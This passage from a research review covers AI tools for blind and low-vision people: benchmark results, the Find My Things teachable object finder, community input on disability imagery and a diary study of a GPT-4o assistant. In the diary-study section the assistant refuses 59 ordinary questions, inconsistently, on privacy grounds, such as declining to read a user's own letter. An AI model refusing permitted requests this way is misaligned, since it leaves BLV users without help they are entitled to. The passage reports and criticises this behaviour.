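The researchers had left out any photograph in which they could not identify the product themselves, so even the flawed ones contained enough information for a person to identify the product. A person would probably still have made some mistakes. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that blur reduced the accuracy of every model tested, but seven models, including three leading ones, lost about as much accuracy as sighted people did. That test used simple greyscale pictures from 16 categories, though, and recognising those is much easier than reading the flavour on a blurry soup can.

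Scores on VizWiz may also be too high, because its photographs have been public since 2018. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, note that most large models were probably trained on them. In their own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described 92 of the photographs without the user's question, and they judged 63% of the descriptions accurate. This rose to 76% when they gave the model questions that BLV people had asked about similar pictures, so some failures may come from a lack of information about what BLV people want to know.

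Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* that open models answered questions about VizWiz photographs correctly but struggled to locate the part of the image that contained the answer.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 BLV people use an app based on GPT-4o in their everyday lives for two weeks. The app's descriptions of their photographs scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older captioning model in an earlier study. But 22% of its answers to questions about the photographs were wrong. Some of the errors were dangerous and hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

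Guiding someone as they move is harder still. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos. BLV people recorded or shared 530 of them, and trained annotators staged the rest. GPT-5 did best overall, scoring 62.9 out of 100 for answering questions and 51.7 for step-by-step guidance, but only 21.9 for timely warnings about things like steps and obstacles. Some models gave instructions that assumed the user could see, such as telling someone looking for an object to "pick it up". GPT-5 also graded the answers and guidance, which may have raised its own scores on those two tasks.

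## Studies with users and disability communities

Find My Things, the phone app that the Tai X team developed using ORBIT, helps blind people pick up objects such as keys by recognising them in video and guiding the user to them. In *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI*, Morrison, Grayson and colleagues (2023) describe how they designed and tested the app. Massiceti was one of the seven authors and, according to Microsoft Research's *Find My Things* (2024), the project's lead machine learning engineer.

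### How Find My Things works

To teach the app an object, the user touches the phone to it, taps the screen and pulls the phone back, much as ORBIT's contributors did. If the object leaves the picture, the phone vibrates and a voice gives a direction, such as "move left". The app saves a frame each time the camera moves two millimetres, until it has 200, so each video covers about 40 centimetres of movement. The user makes four videos, showing different sides of the object and using a table, a chair and the floor as backgrounds.

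The app then picks 20 frames from each video and averages their features to get a prototype, as in the ORBIT experiments. This runs on the phone and takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro.

Later, the user picks the object from a list and sweeps the camera around the room. Comparing a whole frame with the prototype would show only whether the object was probably in view, so the app has to do more to locate it:

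1. It cuts the frame into boxes of different sizes and scores each one by how well it matches the prototype.
2. It averages the centres of the boxes that pass a medium threshold, giving more weight to higher scores. If two boxes centred 100 and 200 pixels from the left edge score 0.6 and 0.9, the estimate is (0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 200) / 1.5 = 160 pixels.
3. If the estimate falls inside a box that passes a higher threshold, the app converts it into a position in the room, using the phone's depth sensor or software that detects surfaces.
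4. It beeps faster and at a higher pitch as the user gets closer, and vibrates more strongly, until the object is within arm's reach.

The range is about four metres.

On a 2024 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* with Massiceti, Grayson recalled a "graveyard" of discarded prototypes. The team discarded machine learning models too. It ran about 790 experiments on ORBIT to get ten candidate models, then cut these to five using recordings from the app. Finally, team members held up two phones running different models and searched for the same object with both. They chose the model that felt best to use, because small delays were frustrating and the remaining differences in the scores meant little in practice. A larger model based on CLIP was more accurate on ORBIT than the small one they chose (74.8% against 69.8%), but it was much slower on a phone.

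The experiments also showed that users did not need to film well. With flawless teaching frames, average accuracy was 90.5%. When 80% of the frames were both blurred and badly framed, it rose to 97.0%, probably because flawed frames look more like what the camera captures during a search. Using more than 20 frames per video lowered accuracy by three to four points.

### What the citizen designers changed

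Eight BLV people aged 14 to 25 joined the project as "citizen designers" through VICTA, a British charity. Three read Braille and five read enlarged print. Over four months they attended three day-long workshops, where they learned about design and computer vision, partly from tactile models, and tried prototypes.

Several features came from these sessions. The designers found constant guidance stressful, so the app gives feedback only when the object leaves the picture. Filming however they liked took much more thought, so the team settled on one fixed movement. The designers asked for vibration because a talking phone attracts attention in public. Karolina Pakėnaitė, a designer who is deafblind, told Microsoft Research that it would benefit "me and everyone else".

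The designers also preferred trying the app to seeing an accuracy score, because a score did not show whether the app would spot their keys on a tartan carpet. The app therefore returns to the search screen after each new object. By testing it this way, they learned some of its weaknesses, such as failing to recognise a plain ball that they had filmed on a table of the same colour. But they could also draw the wrong lesson. One designer filmed her headphones from far away, mistakenly hoping that this would help the app recognise them at a distance.

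In the same Microsoft article, Massiceti warned against researchers who "parachute in" believing they already know what a marginalised community needs. The workshops partly avoided this. They covered when people would use the app, how they would teach it and how it would guide them, so the designers had more influence over these details than over the decision to build an object finder.

### Testing the app

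The main test had 15 participants, mostly from an employment programme run by the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. All used smartphones regularly and had tried Seeing AI. Three citizen designers also took part, though it is unclear from the paper whether they are among the 15. Each person taught the app to recognise three objects and searched for each one twice, in their own surroundings and without a researcher present. They then taught it two more and used it freely for a week.

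Morrison and colleagues count 71 of 86 searches (83%) as successes, meaning that the person found the object and thought the app had helped at least somewhat. They exclude another 30 searches that had technical problems, such as the tracking software failing to start. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 61%, which is closer to what a user of that version would have experienced. The study also didn't compare the app with searching by hand, so it can't show how much time the app saved or how many objects people would have found without it.

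The recordings provide a check on what people reported. When an object was in view and within four metres, the app located it correctly 72.4% of the time. It mistook a piece of white fluff for a white laptop charger and had trouble with a white earphone on a white tile. In 13 of the 86 searches, phones without a depth sensor failed to guide people to the right place.

The app was also bad at telling similar objects apart. In early tests, the model confused things like a red marker and a green one and assigned very high confidence to its wrong answers, so the team advised people to teach it objects that look different. This rules out distinguishing things that feel the same, such as bottles of shampoo, a use of teachable recognisers that BLV people had especially liked in an earlier study by other researchers.

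Twelve of the 15 participants said they felt more confident finding their things with the app, and nine thought it would help them search discreetly in public or at work. The sample is too small to show much about BLV people in general. It was also not random, and even in a random sample, 12 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about 55% to 93%. The study is better evidence that people can teach such a system at home without help, since all 15 said they quickly learned how.

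Find My Things is now part of Seeing AI's World channel, but the published results are for the earlier, standalone app.

### Teaching or larger datasets

Massiceti had made the general case for such systems in 2021 in *Research talk: Bucket of me*, a presentation at a Microsoft research summit. Technology companies promise products tailored to "me", but their AI systems sort people into broad categories, or buckets. Massiceti argued that few-shot learning lets people who fit none of these buckets define a "bucket of me" with their own data. The Tai X team used the same reasoning to argue against relying on larger datasets.

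The argument is strongest for personal belongings. Even a larger dataset with more keys is very unlikely to include a particular user's keys. Participants in the Find My Things study taught the app 58 objects of 37 kinds, and 25 of those kinds came up only once. These included pliers, a Braille stylus and balls for a tumble dryer. Two people taught the app to recognise their guide dogs. A developer would be unlikely to put all of these on a standard list.

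But larger datasets and teaching complement each other. In Massiceti's CLIP study, a few example images helped most when the model had already been trained on a very large collection. Find My Things needs only a few videos from each user because its model has already been trained on ORBIT.

Teaching puts work on users that sighted people don't have, such as making four videos of their keys before they can look for them, and people with unusual needs would have to do the most teaching. Morrison and colleagues accept that the benefit has to justify the effort. They found that teaching an object took 2.4 minutes on average, and about one minute after three or four objects. They also argue that developers should do most of the experimenting, so that users don't have to work out what makes a good example. *Find My Things* (Wen, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit of four videos as an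 example, since people who added more in the hope of better results made the app worse.

This is a good solution for a few important possessions, but a less convincing one for everything a person might want to recognise. Some participants pointed out that people can't teach the app something they didn't expect to lose. A study lasting a few weeks also can't show whether people would keep teaching the app as they replace their belongings.

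### Disability in generated images

When an image generator draws blind people badly, everyone who looks at its pictures sees the result, and one person cannot fix that by teaching their own phone. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take for whole communities to do the teaching, in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. Massiceti was one of 17 authors, three from disability organisations and 14 from Microsoft. The paper does not specify what each contributed.

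The researchers worked with three organisations for three months. They chose groups that image generators portrayed especially badly, according to an internal Microsoft review. Each organisation received funding and appointed a project lead, who spent three days a week on the work and consulted other members.

| Whom the organisation represents | Size | Whom the lead consulted | Who was missing |
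|---|---|---|---|
| BLV people in Kenya | Over 3,000 learners | 16 younger adults in Nairobi | Rural members and children |
| People of short stature in Kenya | Over 600 members | More than 50 adults | Elderly members |
| People with dwarfism in the US | Over 7,500 members | Board members and committee chairs | An LGBTQ group, among others |

The researchers built a tool, the Community Library Creator, as the project went along. Because abstract questions about values had produced vague answers, the leads began by choosing about ten pictures that represented their community well and explaining why. They then arranged their main themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, and discussed the themes with community members. Next, they collected about 400 photographs, explained why each was a good representation and marked up to five important people, animals or objects in it. Finally,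 each lead rated, from one to five, about 300 images that three AI generators had produced from prompts based on the photographs.

The communities wanted different things, even when they shared a theme or a disability. For "work", the American organisation wanted to see people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs, while the Kenyan short-stature organisation wanted leaders such as politicians, as well as bartenders and tea pickers. The Kenyan lead also preferred the term "people of short stature", while the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism".

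Members could also disagree with one another. At the Nairobi workshop, some BLV people worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but did not want to exclude rural members. The project lead consulted rural members, met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme. The American lead said some images should still show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because this is part of their experience.

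The ratings show why local knowledge matters. One generated image showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead rated it bad because the woman looked like a child in uniform and the stool was unsafe. The stools people actually use fold up and have a second step. An automatic check for "a stool" would have missed these differences. Thieme and colleagues note that common scoring methods, including one based on CLIP, often give low scores to accurate pictures of assistive devices and high scores to wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as paper.

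Turning these judgements into data was difficult. The researchers wanted about 20 photographs for each of 20 sub-themes, so that no theme would dominate. But the BLV organisation found only seven photographs for the digital economy, and the American one had to represent about 400 types of dwarfism. Getting consent for pictures of children was also hard, so adult members of the American organisation donated photographs from their own childhoods. At first, the leads did not know which objects mattered to an AI system and marked irrelevant ones, such as a wall clock.

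Three organisations are enough to show that no single definition of good representation suits everyone with the same disability, but too few to show which preferences are common, and one lead's ratings can't represent thousands of members. The researchers removed clearly offensive images before the rating task, so the scores do not measure how often generators produce them. They also did not train a generator on the photographs, so it is still unknown whether this work leads to better pictures.

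In 2024, a separate team led by Kelly Mack held focus groups with 25 disabled people about the faults of generated images. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary, the images tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely or incapable, and emphasised assistive devices so much that participants called the images "dehumanizing". The Kenyan BLV lead, by contrast, wanted assistive devices in almost all his pictures of education. These views are compatible, because he wanted the pictures to show people using the devices, with their hands in the right place, often alongside others. Asking what a good picture looks like produced a more useful instruction than asking only about faults, which might have suggested showing fewer devices.

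### Assistants in daily use

In a two-week diary study unconnected with Massiceti, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues followed 20 BLV people who chose their own photographs and questions. They found that GPT-4o described the photographs accurately but often answered questions about them incorrectly. They also recorded what the participants wanted to know and how they reacted.

Many benchmarks have one question per image, but participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of their 551 diary entries. One, who makes clay sculptures, wanted to know how his work looked to a sighted person. Another checked that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. The app correctly answered 57% of the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photographs. It did worst at reading text, the most common request, where 64 of 156 answers were correct or partly correct.

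The app refused to answer 59 of the questions, often because the content seemed private. It was inconsistent, refusing to read one participant's letter but reading out details of another's salary. Sighted people can read their own post without the app, so these refusals affect BLV users more.

Participants also trusted the app more than its answers justified. They gave it one of the two lowest trust scores in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries, though many of its answers were wrong. It told one person that a piece of cheese had no blue mould, and only a sighted friend noticed the mistake. A benchmark would count this as one wrong answer without measuring the risk that the person would eat mouldy cheese.

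The percentages apply to a model from August 2024. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, so the percentages are likely to change more than the kinds of problem the researchers found. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and some contributed far more entries than others. The researchers had also told the model to keep its first description to one sentence, which encouraged follow-up questions and left less room for errors in the descriptions.

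People also wanted different things from the same app. The sculptor liked to ask for more and more detail, while the runner preferred apps that gave her more information without so many questions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend letting users set how much detail they get and how the app handles private material. This resembles Massiceti's idea of a system that people adapt to themselves. The Tai X team has said it is exploring how to bring teachable AI to generative models, but users would need to teach such an assistant how they want to be helped as well as what their belongings look like.
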